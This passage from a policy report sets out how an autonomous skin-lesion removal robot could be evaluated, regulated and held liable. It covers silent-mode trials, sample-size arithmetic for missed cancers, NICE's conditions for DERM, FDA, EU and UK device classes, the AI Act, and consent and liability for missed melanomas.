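After bench testing and before the robot treats its first patient, the software can run in silent mode, assessing real patients while doctors treat them as usual without seeing its results. *From scanner to scalpel* (Saini, Jassar and colleagues, 2026) recommends this step before live use where feasible, and *A life-cycle approach to digital health technology assessment* (Kanakapura Sriranga, Vasey and colleagues, 2026) includes it as "shadow mode". It suits skin lesions particularly well because doctors already cut out lesions they think are benign. If a clinic sends every specimen to the laboratory, researchers can count the cancers that the software would have cleared as benign, without exposing patients to new risk. Silent mode could provide most of the evidence about diagnosis,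 though none about the robot's cutting.

Developers should set the order of the first operations in advance. *Prospective development study of the Versius Surgical System* describes surgeons who used a new robot to operate through the mouth and moved, as planned, from benign to malignant cases. A skin robot would never be meant to treat malignant cases, so developers should order its cases by how much harm an error would do, starting with skin tags and ending with flat moles.

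Marcus and colleagues argue that a high-risk device may not be suitable for a first study in humans if it addresses no unmet need or is not economically viable. This ethical condition may be hard for this robot to meet, because most benign lesions need no treatment and a nurse or GP can remove many of the others in minutes. Before asking volunteers to accept the risk, a developer would have to show that patients wait too long for removals they need, or that the robot would make those removals safer.

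*Health technology assessment of surgical robots* explains why drug-style trials suit surgery poorly, but its reasons apply less to an autonomous skin robot. Surgical results normally depend on the surgeon's skill, whereas robots with the same software should all operate alike. Surgical techniques keep changing, but developers can freeze the software for the length of a trial, as Saini and colleagues recommend. Patients and surgeons may refuse randomisation, but MiSTIC randomised 568 patients having minor skin surgery.

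A trial could mislead if the robot chose its own patients. Nagy and Haidegger point out that a beginner who takes only low-risk patients may have a lower patient death rate than an expert. The robot should therefore assess everyone first, and the researchers should randomise only the patients it accepts and publish how many it turned away.

The IDEAL stage that a developer claims also needs checking. *Identifying and reporting modifications to surgical innovation* describes a study that labelled a simulation stage 1, its first three patients stage 2a and the next 15 stage 2b. Under IDEAL, these would usually be stages 0, 1 and 2a. A company that made the same mistake could present a study of 15 patients as stage 2b (exploration), which is meant to show how a device performs across many kinds of patient and clinic.

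### How many lesions are enough

A study that finds no cancers among the lesions a robot has cleared can only put an upper limit on the rate of missed cancers. If a share p of cleared lesions are malignant, the chance of finding no cancers among n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% confidence limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is roughly 3 ÷ n. If researchers examine 3,000 cleared lesions and find no cancer, they can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. This limit is one-sided, and a two-sided 95% interval would need about 3,700 lesions to reach the same upper limit.

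Few programs could pass a test that allowed no cancers among 3,000 cleared lesions. With a residual cancer risk of 0.44%, those lesions would contain about 13 cancers. Even in a cosmetic clinic where the risk was 1 in 2,000, the chance of finding none would be only 22%. A more useful test would allow up to three cancers. Finding three in 3,000 would put the upper limit on the risk at 0.26%, below even the lowest human error rate, about 0.3% for lumps under the skin. A program with a true risk of 1 in 2,000 would pass about 93% of the time, and one with a risk of 0.44% would almost never pass.

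Measuring sensitivity for melanoma takes far more lesions, because only melanomas count toward it. If a program flags 59 out of 59 melanomas, its sensitivity is above 95% with 95% confidence, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. In MiSTIC, 2 of about 490 examined lesions were melanomas. At that rate, researchers would need histology for about 14,500 lesions to find 59 melanomas. This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on two cases, and the 95% confidence interval for the melanoma rate gives a range of 4,000 to 120,000 lesions.

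A good program could also easily fail a test that requires it to flag 59 melanomas in a row, since one that catches 97% of melanomas would pass only about one time in six. A study would need about 630 melanomas to have an 80% chance of showing that such a program's sensitivity is above 95%. At MiSTIC's melanoma rate, that would take more than 150,000 lesions. DERM flagged 59 of 59 melanomas in 2023, but its measured sensitivity fell to 97% as the number of cases grew.

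A sensitivity above 90% is a more practical target for first use, provided that the robot keeps the tissue. This is already higher than 81%, the lowest result among dermatologists in the systematic review of doctors' accuracy. A study with 76 melanomas would be enough to show that a program meets the target if the program missed no more than three. A program with a true sensitivity of 97% would pass about four times in five. Finding that many melanomas would take about 18,600 lesions, which ten clinics that each removed 20 a day could supply in under five months. Registries could then show over several years whether the program's sensitivity also exceeds 95%.

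Developers could reject a poor program quickly by testing it in specialist clinics, where they would find melanomas faster. The PROVE-AI study, for example, included 95 melanomas among 603 lesions. But a dermatologist had already found those lesions suspicious, and the greatest danger for a removal robot is a melanoma that looks like an ordinary mole to everyone. A program that does well in specialist clinics therefore still needs testing on consecutive patients in ordinary clinics.

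The comparative trial has a different purpose, which is to rule out a meaningful rise in complications. The number of patients needed in each group is about:

n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ d²

Here p is the usual complication rate, and d is the largest rise that the researchers would accept. The value 1.96 sets a 2.5% limit on the chance of accepting a robot whose complication rate is higher by d. The value 1.28 gives a 90% chance of accepting a robot that is no worse than the doctors. The GPs in the British audit recorded complications, mostly minor, after about 2% of operations. With p at 2% and d at one percentage point, each group needs about 4,100 patients, so the trial needs about 8,200 altogether, more than 14 times as many as in MiSTIC.

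Even a trial of this size could rule out only a rise in complications of more than one percentage point, so the rate could still rise by half, from 2% to 3%. Ruling out a rise of half a point would take four times as many patients. A one-point margin seems acceptable for minor infections and reopened wounds, but it is far too lenient for serious injuries. These are too rare for the trial to measure, so researchers would have to count them separately and follow them in a registry.

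### Why every early specimen should go to the laboratory

Verification bias arose in the DERM trials because doctors did not biopsy many of the lesions that looked harmless, so any cancers among them could go uncounted. In the worked example of 10,000 lesions, the program defers 570 of the 600 cancers and clears the other 30. If clinicians find all the deferred cancers but the laboratory examines only one in ten of the cleared lesions, it will find about 3 of the 30 missed cancers. Researchers who count only known cancers will then report a sensitivity of 570 ÷ 573, or 99.5%, when the true figure is 95%.

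Missing outcomes in DERM's NHS record could bias estimates of its sensitivity. NICE reports that the company's data covered 85,955 lesions up to November 2023, but only 27,747 of them had been assessed by a recent version in hospital services and had a final outcome usable for calculating sensitivity. DERM could have missed more cancers among the lesions without a usable outcome, though the missing data do not prove that it did.

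If staff choose one in ten specimens at random for examination, researchers can correct the estimate by multiplying the number of cancers found by ten. The result will be imprecise, because 3 cancers among 689 examined lesions are compatible with a residual risk from about 0.1% to 1.3%. If staff choose the lesions that look odd, no simple correction is reliable. The laboratory should therefore examine every specimen during the early stages. A random sample could replace full histology later, one type of lesion at a time. Pathologists should also read some specimens twice, because they had mistaken nearly half of the missed melanomas in the German registry for something else.

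A robot that destroys tissue cannot produce this evidence. Its developers would first have to test the same software in a service that cuts lesions out, and the results would apply only to the same kinds of lesion and patient.

### Evidence for each skin tone and body site

A good overall result can hide poor performance by the robot in some groups of patients, and the public seems to care about this. In a study described in the University of Bristol's *People want AI skin cancer checks to be safe* (2026), more than 2,300 patients, members of the public and GPs chose between hypothetical AI tools for detecting skin cancer. They strongly supported testing on a wide range of skin tones, though avoiding missed cancers mattered most to all of them, especially the GPs.

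Testing melanoma detection on dark skin is very difficult. NICE notes that melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma are 20 to 30 times more likely in people from White ethnic groups. If melanomas were 25 times rarer among lesions on dark skin than in MiSTIC, researchers would need about 360,000 lesions to find 59 melanomas.

Missing no melanomas on dark skin would also be weak evidence that the software is accurate. Even a program that cleared every lesion without analysing it would have about a 60% chance of missing no melanoma in 3,000 lesions on dark skin. A low cancer rate among cleared lesions may therefore reflect only the rarity of the disease. To measure sensitivity, developers could collect confirmed melanomas on dark skin from hospitals in many countries. False alarms can be measured in ordinary clinics, because that requires only benign lesions. Until both results are available, a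 clinician should review lesions on dark skin.

Evidence about cutting does not carry over from one part of the body to another either, because the skin of an eyelid is much thinner than that of the back, and there is little fat over the shin. The calculation used for melanomas also applies here. If the robot stays within its depth limit in 59 out of 59 removals at one site, more than 95% of its cuts there should be within the limit. That is enough to begin wider supervised use at that site, but not to remove the supervisor, because up to 1 cut in 20 could still be too deep.

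### Retesting after an update

A robot's record applies only to the software and hardware that produced it. The IDEAL Collaboration's *The IDEAL Robotics Colloquium* (2024) argues that AI and growing autonomy make one-off evaluation of surgical robots obsolete, and Kanakapura Sriranga and colleagues argue the same for all digital health products. Saini and colleagues would return each major update to an earlier stage of evaluation, chosen according to what has changed.

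Researchers can test a new deferral threshold without new patients by recalculating the results from stored scores. For a retrained classifier, they can run old images with known histology through both versions and examine the lesions that the two classify differently. Suppose the new version clears 40 lesions that the old one deferred, and 2 of them are cancers. Overall sensitivity may hardly have changed, but 5% of the newly cleared lesions are malignant, more than twice the 2.2% threshold in the earlier example. The developers must not train on the images used for this test, so someone else should hold them. A short period in silent mode should follow, because patients and cameras change over time.

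Researchers have to return to pig skin to test a new blade or cutting motion. A new camera also counts as an update, since DERM often labelled the same lesion differently when staff used another phone. Researchers should report each version's results separately, or an old version's long good record could hide the faults of a new one.

### NICE's conditions for DERM

NICE's decision on DERM is the closest precedent for allowing autonomous software into skin care before the evidence is complete. In its August 2024 research plan, NICE said more research was needed before the NHS could use the software. A panel then considered complaints about the process, including about whether the committee had properly weighed the benefits and risks of using DERM while research continued. The final guidance, published in May 2025, allowed conditional use for three years.

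NICE's guidance requires regular monitoring of DERM's performance and a clinician's review for people with black or brown skin. It also allows for further safeguards when necessary, such as national oversight or a clinician's review of other cases. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) makes the company responsible for collecting the data. NICE checks progress after six months and then every year, and may withdraw the guidance if the data are late or unlikely to answer its questions. The company must also report new safety concerns and significant changes to the software.

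The plan allows the company to compare hospitals that use DERM with similar ones that do not, or to compare the same hospital before and after it starts using DERM. It does not require a randomised trial. Hospitals in a before-and-after study should record how many lesions DERM cannot assess, and why, which would fill the gap that Anderson and colleagues criticised.

NICE last reviewed the guidance in March 2026. It left the recommendations unchanged but changed the evidence it asks for. A comparison of DERM's accuracy with that of dermatologists working from photographs is now supporting rather than essential evidence. Data on workload, waiting, cost, and accuracy in people with black or brown skin are still essential. The company must collect data on DERM with and without a clinician's review.

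Putting workload ahead of accuracy is defensible for DERM, because NICE rates the existing evidence on comparative accuracy as good but indirect, and the NHS does not yet know whether the software saves dermatologists' time. For a removal robot, accuracy should come first because the robot cuts based on its own diagnosis. NICE's plan still treats diagnostic accuracy as essential for any new product that joins the evaluation.

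The precedent has two other weaknesses. The grounds for withdrawal concern data collection, and the plan does not set a number of missed cancers at which hospitals should stop using DERM. Wide adoption also makes comparisons harder, because South East England will have no hospitals without DERM once the roll-out that Stanciuc reported is complete. If the trusts started using DERM in a random order, researchers could compare early and late starters.

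### The harm done by waiting

A strong argument against demanding this much evidence is that long waits already harm patients. NICE cites a backlog of 441,000 dermatology referrals in England in July 2024, with only 63% of patients seen within the 18-week target. People with painful skin diseases such as psoriasis wait longer because urgent cancer referrals take priority. The company told NICE that a third of high-risk skin cancers are mistakenly referred to routine services, where patients may wait up to 12 months. Patients from Black and Asian ethnic groups are more often placed on routine lists, so they could also be harmed if routine use is delayed for their protection.

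NICE's *AI skin cancer detection system gets green light for conditional NHS use* says that DERM could roughly halve urgent referrals to dermatologists. The guidance applies that estimate only to lesions that DERM can assess, which leaves out about a quarter, so the overall reduction would be nearer 40%. NICE was also not sure that dermatologists would gain much time, because many discharged patients may join the non-urgent queue.

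This argument is weaker for a removal robot, which would not provide the diagnosis that most people in the urgent queue are waiting for. The robot could help people whose growths bleed or hurt, and it might free some of the time doctors spend on minor surgery.

A staged approach also reduces the harm from delay, because patients in the later studies receive treatment while researchers gather the evidence. Only the riskiest uses, such as removal without histology, have to wait until the end.

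### When to widen use and when to stop

*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* (Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026) puts machines that can start irreversible actions by themselves in its highest risk group. For these it recommends randomised trials, compulsory registries, monthly performance reports and triggers that shut the machine down automatically. But its table gives the minimum number of procedures and the deadline for reporting an incident only as "X".

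Developers and health services should agree on such numbers before the first operation, so that nobody can choose them to fit the results. The table lists proposed numbers for a robot that keeps the removed tissue. They follow from the calculations above, and better data on the harm from missed cancers could justify changing them.

| Decision | Proposed criterion |
|---|---|
| Begin cutting in patients | In silent mode, no more than 3 cancers among 3,000 lesions that the software would have cleared; no cut outside the boundary in live animals |
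| Stop having a surgeon approve each plan at one body site | 59 consecutive removals there within the depth limit, and no wrong lesion |
| Begin routine use | No more than 3 misses among 76 melanomas; a trial that rules out a one-point rise in complications; no more than 1% of specimens unexamined |
| Include patients with dark skin without a clinician's review | The same melanoma test on confirmed cases in dark skin, and a similar rate of false alarms |
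| Examine only a random sample of one type of lesion | No cancers among 3,000 examined specimens of that type |
| Pause at one clinic | A specimen that staff cannot find, or a cut outside the boundary |
| Pause every robot with the same software | Removal of a wrong lesion, or 4 or more cancers among the latest 3,000 cleared lesions |

The limit of four cancers would sometimes stop a good program by chance. About 7% of separate batches of 3,000 lesions would reach it if the true residual risk were 1 in 2,000, and almost every batch would if the risk were 1 in 200. An occasional unnecessary pause is acceptable because patients with benign lesions can wait while experts examine the missed cancers. A clinic that sees more cancer would reach the limit more often, and it should respond by deferring more cases to clinicians instead of raising the limit.

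Stopping every robot whenever one of them clears a melanoma as benign would make the service unworkable. At MiSTIC's melanoma rate, a program with 97% sensitivity would clear about one melanoma in every 8,000 lesions it assessed, or about six a year in a service that assessed 50,000 lesions annually. Experts should review each case promptly, and stop the robots if several of the melanomas look alike, since that would suggest a type that the software cannot recognise.

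The manufacturer should not apply these limits alone, because each pause costs it money. NICE notes that NHS England has set up an independent data oversight group for DERM, and a similar group could receive laboratory results directly for a removal robot. If an update caused the problem, clinics could return to the previous version while the developers fix it. If the cause is unknown, the robot should go back to silent mode, in which doctors remove the lesions and the software can keep collecting evidence without putting patients at risk.

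## Approval, consent and responsibility for harm

Regulators have so far assessed autonomous diagnosis and autonomous physical procedures separately. In Europe, DERM may decide without a clinician that a lesion is not cancer. In the United States, the blood-drawing robot Aletta may insert a needle into a patient's arm without a person guiding it. No regulator is known to have approved a machine that operates on the basis of its own diagnosis. Such a machine would probably face the strictest review in both places, and approval would not settle who compensates a patient if the machine mistakes a melanoma for a benign lesion.

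### Three American routes to market

The FDA puts medical devices into three classes. Class I devices must meet general controls, which apply to every device. Class II devices must also meet special controls, requirements for one type of device, such as a particular test or warning. Class III devices need premarket approval, for which the maker must show that its own device is safe and effective. The maker must also describe how it manufactures the device, and the FDA often inspects the factory before deciding.

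Most class II devices take an easier route called 510(k) clearance. The maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. According to the FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026), the new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, it must also be as safe and effective as the predicate and raise no different questions of safety.

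A new kind of device has no predicate, so it starts in class III. Its maker can ask for De Novo classification, which moves the device into a lower class if the FDA accepts that general and special controls can manage the risks. Makers of later devices can then use it as a predicate.

Of the 49 surgical robots that Lee and colleagues reviewed, 44 came through 510(k), the easier route, and 5 through De Novo. The 44 included the hair-transplant robot ARTAS. Only 19 of the 49 had clinical test data. Lee and colleagues warn of "predicate creep", in which each device closely resembles the last but many small changes add up to a very different machine.

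### The terms of Aletta's authorisation

The FDA authorised Aletta, a blood-drawing robot, on 19 August 2026 through De Novo, which the agency describes as a route for new types of low- to moderate-risk device. The FDA limits Aletta to adults in outpatient settings, under a supervisor trained in drawing blood. One supervisor may oversee up to three machines. The supervisor must start each session and remain available throughout, but the patient may press the button that begins the draw.

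The FDA's announcement does not mention any duty to refer patients Aletta turns away to a human. Epocrates expects clinics to send them to a phlebotomist, as staff did in the Dutch trial. Approval of a lesion-removal robot should explicitly require such referrals, because a patient it turns away may have cancer.

The FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* database now lists robotic blood collection as a class II device type, and the definition allows the device to work "in an automated or autonomous manner". Autonomy alone therefore does not put a device in class III. According to MedTech Dive, other companies can now bring blood-drawing robots to market through 510(k) if they meet the special controls set for Aletta, which cover labelling, performance tests and clinical tests.

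The precedent is limited because the FDA's comparison with trained staff covers only the draws that Aletta attempted, and epocrates notes that the clinical data behind the comparison have not yet been published. A wrong removal can also do far more harm than a failed blood draw.

### Why a removal robot would probably need full approval

The FDA's March 2026 order on skin-cancer aids is a better guide to the diagnostic half of the robot's work. It moved MelaFind, Nevisense and similar devices from class III to class II. Dermatologists use these devices for extra information when deciding whether to biopsy a suspicious lesion. The FDA relied heavily on that limited role, reasoning that standalone use "would present greater risks". The order does not cover general screening or triage, and the FDA would want more data before allowing either.

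The FDA's advisory panel disagreed even about this limited step. Most members thought there was too little information to set adequate special controls, and some wanted the devices to stay in class III. The panel also advised that a device working alone should meet higher thresholds for sensitivity and specificity than one that assists a doctor.

The FDA now requires devices that assist doctors to have a sensitivity of at least 90% for lesions with a high potential to spread, unless the maker can justify a lower figure. The maker must also show that doctors are more accurate with the device than without it, and test it across ages, body sites and skin types. The previous section proposed that a removal robot's sensitivity for melanoma should be above 90%, with 95% confidence, before routine use. The FDA could well require more, since no dermatologist would check the robot's diagnosis.

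A removal robot therefore has no obvious predicate, because ARTAS cuts skin without checking it for cancer and MelaFind, which does check, leaves the decision to a doctor. De Novo would be possible only if special controls could make it safe to cut on the basis of an unsupervised diagnosis. A manufacturer might be able to argue this for a robot that removed only skin tags and sent every one to a laboratory. A robot that removed moles seems much more likely to need premarket approval. Guzman and colleagues mention an OCT system that helps surgeons judge the margins of breast tumours during an operation. It went to the FDA for premarket approval even though a surgeon still decides what to cut.

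A company might first seek De Novo authorisation for a robot that removes lesions a doctor has already diagnosed, and then add diagnosis as an upgrade. Adding diagnosis changes the robot's intended use, so the FDA should refuse to clear the upgrade through a 510(k).

### Device classes in Europe and Britain

The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices by risk into classes I (lowest), IIa, IIb and III (highest). For all but the simplest devices, a government-designated private organisation called a notified body checks the evidence and issues a certificate. The maker can then put the CE mark on the device.

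DERM received a class III certificate in February 2025. Skin Analytics' announcement, *DERM makes medical history as world’s first autonomous skin cancer detection system*, describes a program that can clear patients without a doctor checking its work. DermaSensor, which informs a clinician's decision about referral or biopsy, is in class IIb, according to Industrial News' *DermaSensor secures CE mark for detection device*. The difference probably reflects the regulation's rule for software, which reserves class III for decisions that could lead to death or irreversible harm.

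DERM's certificate would be of little help to a robot maker because it concerns detecting cancer, and the announcement does not mention treatment. Using DERM's "benign" label as the signal to operate would be a new intended purpose, which would need its own evidence and certificate. The same applies to DERM Zero.

The robot itself would probably be in class III too. The regulation puts a powered treatment device in that class if its built-in diagnosis largely determines how it treats the patient, as with automatic defibrillators. A robot that uses its own diagnosis to decide whether to cut seems to fit that description.

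Britain still uses older rules, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, under which DERM is only in class IIa, according to Skin Analytics' *Regulatory Certification* page. Those rules place surgical lasers and similar equipment in class IIb, so a robot that used one would probably rank a class lower than in the EU. It could then reach British patients with less scrutiny, unless the regulator changed the rules first. The regulator has been testing how to handle such products in its AI Airlock programme. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that the programme's latest results point to difficulties in defining a product's intended purpose and managing changes to it over time.

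### The EU AI Act

The AI Act adds a second set of duties. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that an AI system counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs a notified body's assessment. A removal robot would qualify, so its maker would have to manage risks, control the quality of the training data, keep technical documents and automatic logs, and design the robot so that people can oversee it. The maker would also have to show that the robot is accurate and secure, and monitor it after sale.

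These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them for medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, is finished and the rest are still in development. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to expect another delay, because the new dates do not depend on the standards.

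A system on the market by that date falls under the high-risk rules only if its maker significantly changes the design afterwards. Systems for public authorities are treated separately. A company that launched a robot in July 2028 would therefore have a reason not to update the robot's software, even if retraining would help it detect more cancers.

Lawmakers may also reduce the duties before they take effect. On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee backed removing requirements that duplicate those in the device regulation, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee still wants hospitals to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. The Parliament and national governments must still agree on a text before any change becomes law.

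### Approving software changes in advance

Under ordinary US rules, a significant change to a cleared device needs a new submission. The FDA's examples include retraining on new data and changing the cut-off that determines the output. Raising a removal robot's deferral threshold would therefore be a regulated change, which a clinic could not treat as a local scheduling decision.

In a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, the tests each must pass, and the benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission. Guzman and colleagues favour such plans at every level of risk, because software improves in small steps and a full review of each one would delay useful corrections. The AI Act has a similar provision for changes that the maker set out at the first assessment.

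For a removal robot, a plan could reasonably cover a lower deferral threshold, or a retrained classifier that passes the comparison on old images described in the previous section. It should not cover a higher threshold, a new body site or a switch from excision to laser, because each exposes patients to a risk that the original evidence did not measure. The FDA also distinguishes software that keeps learning during use from the fixed programs in its order, and a removal robot's software should stay fixed between updates.

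### International guidance on autonomy

IEC TR 60601-4-1, a technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, covers medical electrical equipment with a degree of autonomy. It breaks a task into four functions: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. For each function, the maker works out how much the machine does and how much a person does, then considers what could go wrong in the handover between them.

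Describing autonomy function by function is more informative than assigning a single level. With ARTAS, the machine does much of the monitoring and cutting, but a surgeon approves the plan. A removal robot would also choose between removal and referral, and the most dangerous error, judging a melanoma to be benign, would happen at that step. The report is guidance and sets no limit that a device must meet. Lee and colleagues criticise it for concentrating on technical measures and neglecting how surgeons and robots work together.

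### Who answers for a missed melanoma

Khanna, Raison and colleagues (2025) ask in *At the cutting edge* whether the manufacturer, the hospital or the surgeon should be responsible for an autonomous robot's error, and leave the question open. Existing law partly settles it through two kinds of claim. Product liability makes the manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product, even if it took reasonable care. Negligence applies to anyone who owed the patient a duty of care and fell below the expected standard.

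The likely defendant depends on what went wrong.

| Cause of the missed melanoma | Who would probably answer | What the patient would need |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty update made the software less sensitive | Manufacturer | Test results for both versions |
| A doctor raised the deferral threshold to shorten a queue | Clinic, as the doctor's employer | The stored score, to show that the old threshold would have deferred the lesion |
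| Staff let the robot treat a lesion on an excluded site | Clinic | Photographs and the robot's log |
| The laboratory found the melanoma but nobody told the patient | Clinic | The laboratory report and the clinic's records |
| The software worked as described and was wrong | Possibly nobody | Proof of a defect or of carelessness, which may not exist |

The most common case may be harm from a program that performs as its manufacturer said it would. Under Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are generally entitled to expect. English judges have held, in cases about hip implants, that people are not entitled to expect a medical device never to fail. If a manufacturer had stated that its program misses 3% of melanomas, and it did miss 3%, a patient whose melanoma was missed would struggle to prove a defect. The patient could argue that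 the public is entitled to expect a machine to be as good as a dermatologist, but no court has decided that.

In English law, the doctor who set the threshold would not be negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supported the decision and that opinion stood up to logical scrutiny. No such body of opinion yet exists on deferral thresholds. The doctor would be fairly safe from a finding of negligence if they kept within a limit set by the regulator, but not if they raised the threshold because the clinic was busy.

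Proving that the mistake caused harm is another obstacle. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a GP told a man that a lump under his arm was benign when it was a lymphoma. The delay in treatment cut his estimated chance of long-term survival from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim because he would probably not have been cured even with prompt treatment. In the German melanoma registry, ten-year survival was well above 50% even after a false benign diagnosis. In England, a claim for the lost chance of survival alone would therefore probably fail, although the patient could claim for the extra treatment.

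A patient's right to claim under British product liability law could expire before a melanoma is found. The right ends ten years after the manufacturer supplied the product. For a robot, that period would start when the clinic received it, which could be long before it treated the patient. Doctors have found melanomas up to 11 years after laser treatment. A negligence claim has no such fixed limit, because the usual three years can start when the patient learns of the harm.

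A new EU directive strengthens the patient's position for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, makes manufacturers liable for faulty updates under their control, and allows up to 25 years for claims over injuries that are slow to appear. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively hard to prove. Guzman and colleagues identify a gap where one company builds the robot and another writes the software. The directive helps by letting the patient claim the full amount from either company if both are liable.

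In the United States, the approval route affects an injured patient's right to sue. The Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that premarket approval blocks many state-law claims against the manufacturer, whereas 510(k) clearance generally does not. The law is less settled for devices that enter the market through the De Novo route. Premarket approval, the strictest route, could therefore leave patients with fewer claims, which is a good reason to attach a compensation scheme to it.

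Such a scheme could pay without proof of fault. The previous section estimated that a service assessing 50,000 lesions a year would wrongly clear about six melanomas at a sensitivity of 97%. If each led to a payment of £100,000 (an invented figure), the cost would be £12 per lesion assessed. That seems affordable even for a cheap procedure, and it would close the gap in the last row of the table. The scheme would need to supplement ordinary liability rather than replace it, or manufacturers would have less reason to improve the software.

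### The supervisor as scapegoat

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The supervisor of a removal robot could easily become one. A nurse watching three machines could not catch their fastest or least visible errors, but would still be named in the record.

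Current regulation encourages holding the approving clinician responsible. Lee and colleagues observe that, with today's more autonomous robots, risk is managed by having the surgeon approve what the machine will do, which makes the surgeon responsible as the final decision-maker. This is fair when the supervisor has time to examine the plan and the skill to judge it, but much less fair when they have neither.

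A supervisor should be responsible only for tasks that a person can do. Holding a named person responsible gives them a reason to pay attention, but it cannot make them react faster than people can. Aletta's supervisor checks the order and filling of the tubes and responds to alerts, according to MedTech Dive, and does not choose the vein. A skin robot's supervisor could similarly be responsible for confirming the patient's identity, pressing on a bleeding wound and calling a doctor. The manufacturer would be responsible for the diagnosis and the cut, and the clinic for the number of machines per supervisor.

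An employer usually pays the damages when its staff are negligent. The supervisor could still face a disciplinary hearing or lose a professional licence, so the division of duties should be in writing before the first operation.

### What patients should agree to

British law has required since *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) that doctors tell patients about any risk a reasonable person in their position would consider significant, and about reasonable alternatives. Khanna and colleagues add that patients should know what an autonomous system can do and how far a human operator is involved. For a removal robot, the consent form should state:

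- that software decides whether the lesion is benign, and whether a clinician will check that decision
- that a robot makes the cut, who is in the room, and how many machines that person is watching
- the chance that a cleared lesion is cancer, in a clinic like this one
- whether a laboratory will examine the tissue, and when the result will come
- what happens if the robot stops partway through
- that the patient can have a clinician instead, or leave the lesion alone

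The form should state the chance of cancer carefully, because companies can choose a flattering figure. When Skin Analytics announced DERM's class III certificate, it gave an accuracy of 99.8% in ruling out cancer, but Edge Health had reported that figure for melanoma alone. If the company's later figure of 99.5% is right and both are negative predictive values, the true risk is 0.5%, more than twice the 0.2% that a patient would expect from the announcement. The form should give separate figures for melanoma and for all skin cancers, as numbers of people.

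Patients should consent separately to diagnosis and surgery by a robot, because some might trust a robot to remove a lesion but want a doctor to diagnose it, or the reverse. EU data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone if they significantly affect a person, and generally gives the person a right to human intervention. Britain keeps similar limits for decisions that rely on health data. The right to human intervention is of little use if choosing a doctor adds a year to the wait, so clinics should publish waiting times for both robots and doctors.

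Nobody seems to have asked patients about a machine that both diagnoses and operates. Most patients offered DERM let it decide, and most in Aletta's trial did not ask for a person next time, but people interviewed about semi-autonomous surgery expected a surgeon to be present. DERM does not operate on the skin, so fewer patients might agree to a machine that does.

### What surgeons and other professionals want

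The surgeons' proposal closest to this subject is a draft by Guzman and colleagues for the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons. They want lighter paperwork and quicker approval for low-risk tools such as training simulators and planning software, and they want professional societies to help choose performance measures that matter to patients. But a removal robot would fall into their highest risk group, which needs De Novo or premarket approval, so their faster rules would help it little beyond allowing planned updates.

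Khanna and colleagues, who include urological surgeons, also think that highly autonomous robots should potentially be in class III. They would first ask whether the robot is useful, which is hard to answer for one that removes skin tags. Lee and colleagues see a drawback to this strictness, because premarket approval takes more time and money than small companies may have, and specialties with small device markets could fall behind. Minor skin surgery may be one of these specialties.

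Doctors were divided over even the modest change for skin-cancer aids. Most of the comments to the FDA came from individual medical professionals. Supporters expected better access to care. Opponents feared that untrained people would use the devices or that doctors would rely on them alone, and some argued that only class III would keep the strictest review. In Europe, the device industry has pressed for a single set of rules. Taylor Wessing reports that MedTech Europe and its German counterpart BVMed asked for AI requirements to apply only through the device regulation. The Digital Omnibus did not make this change, but the health committee's position of 3 December comes closer to it.
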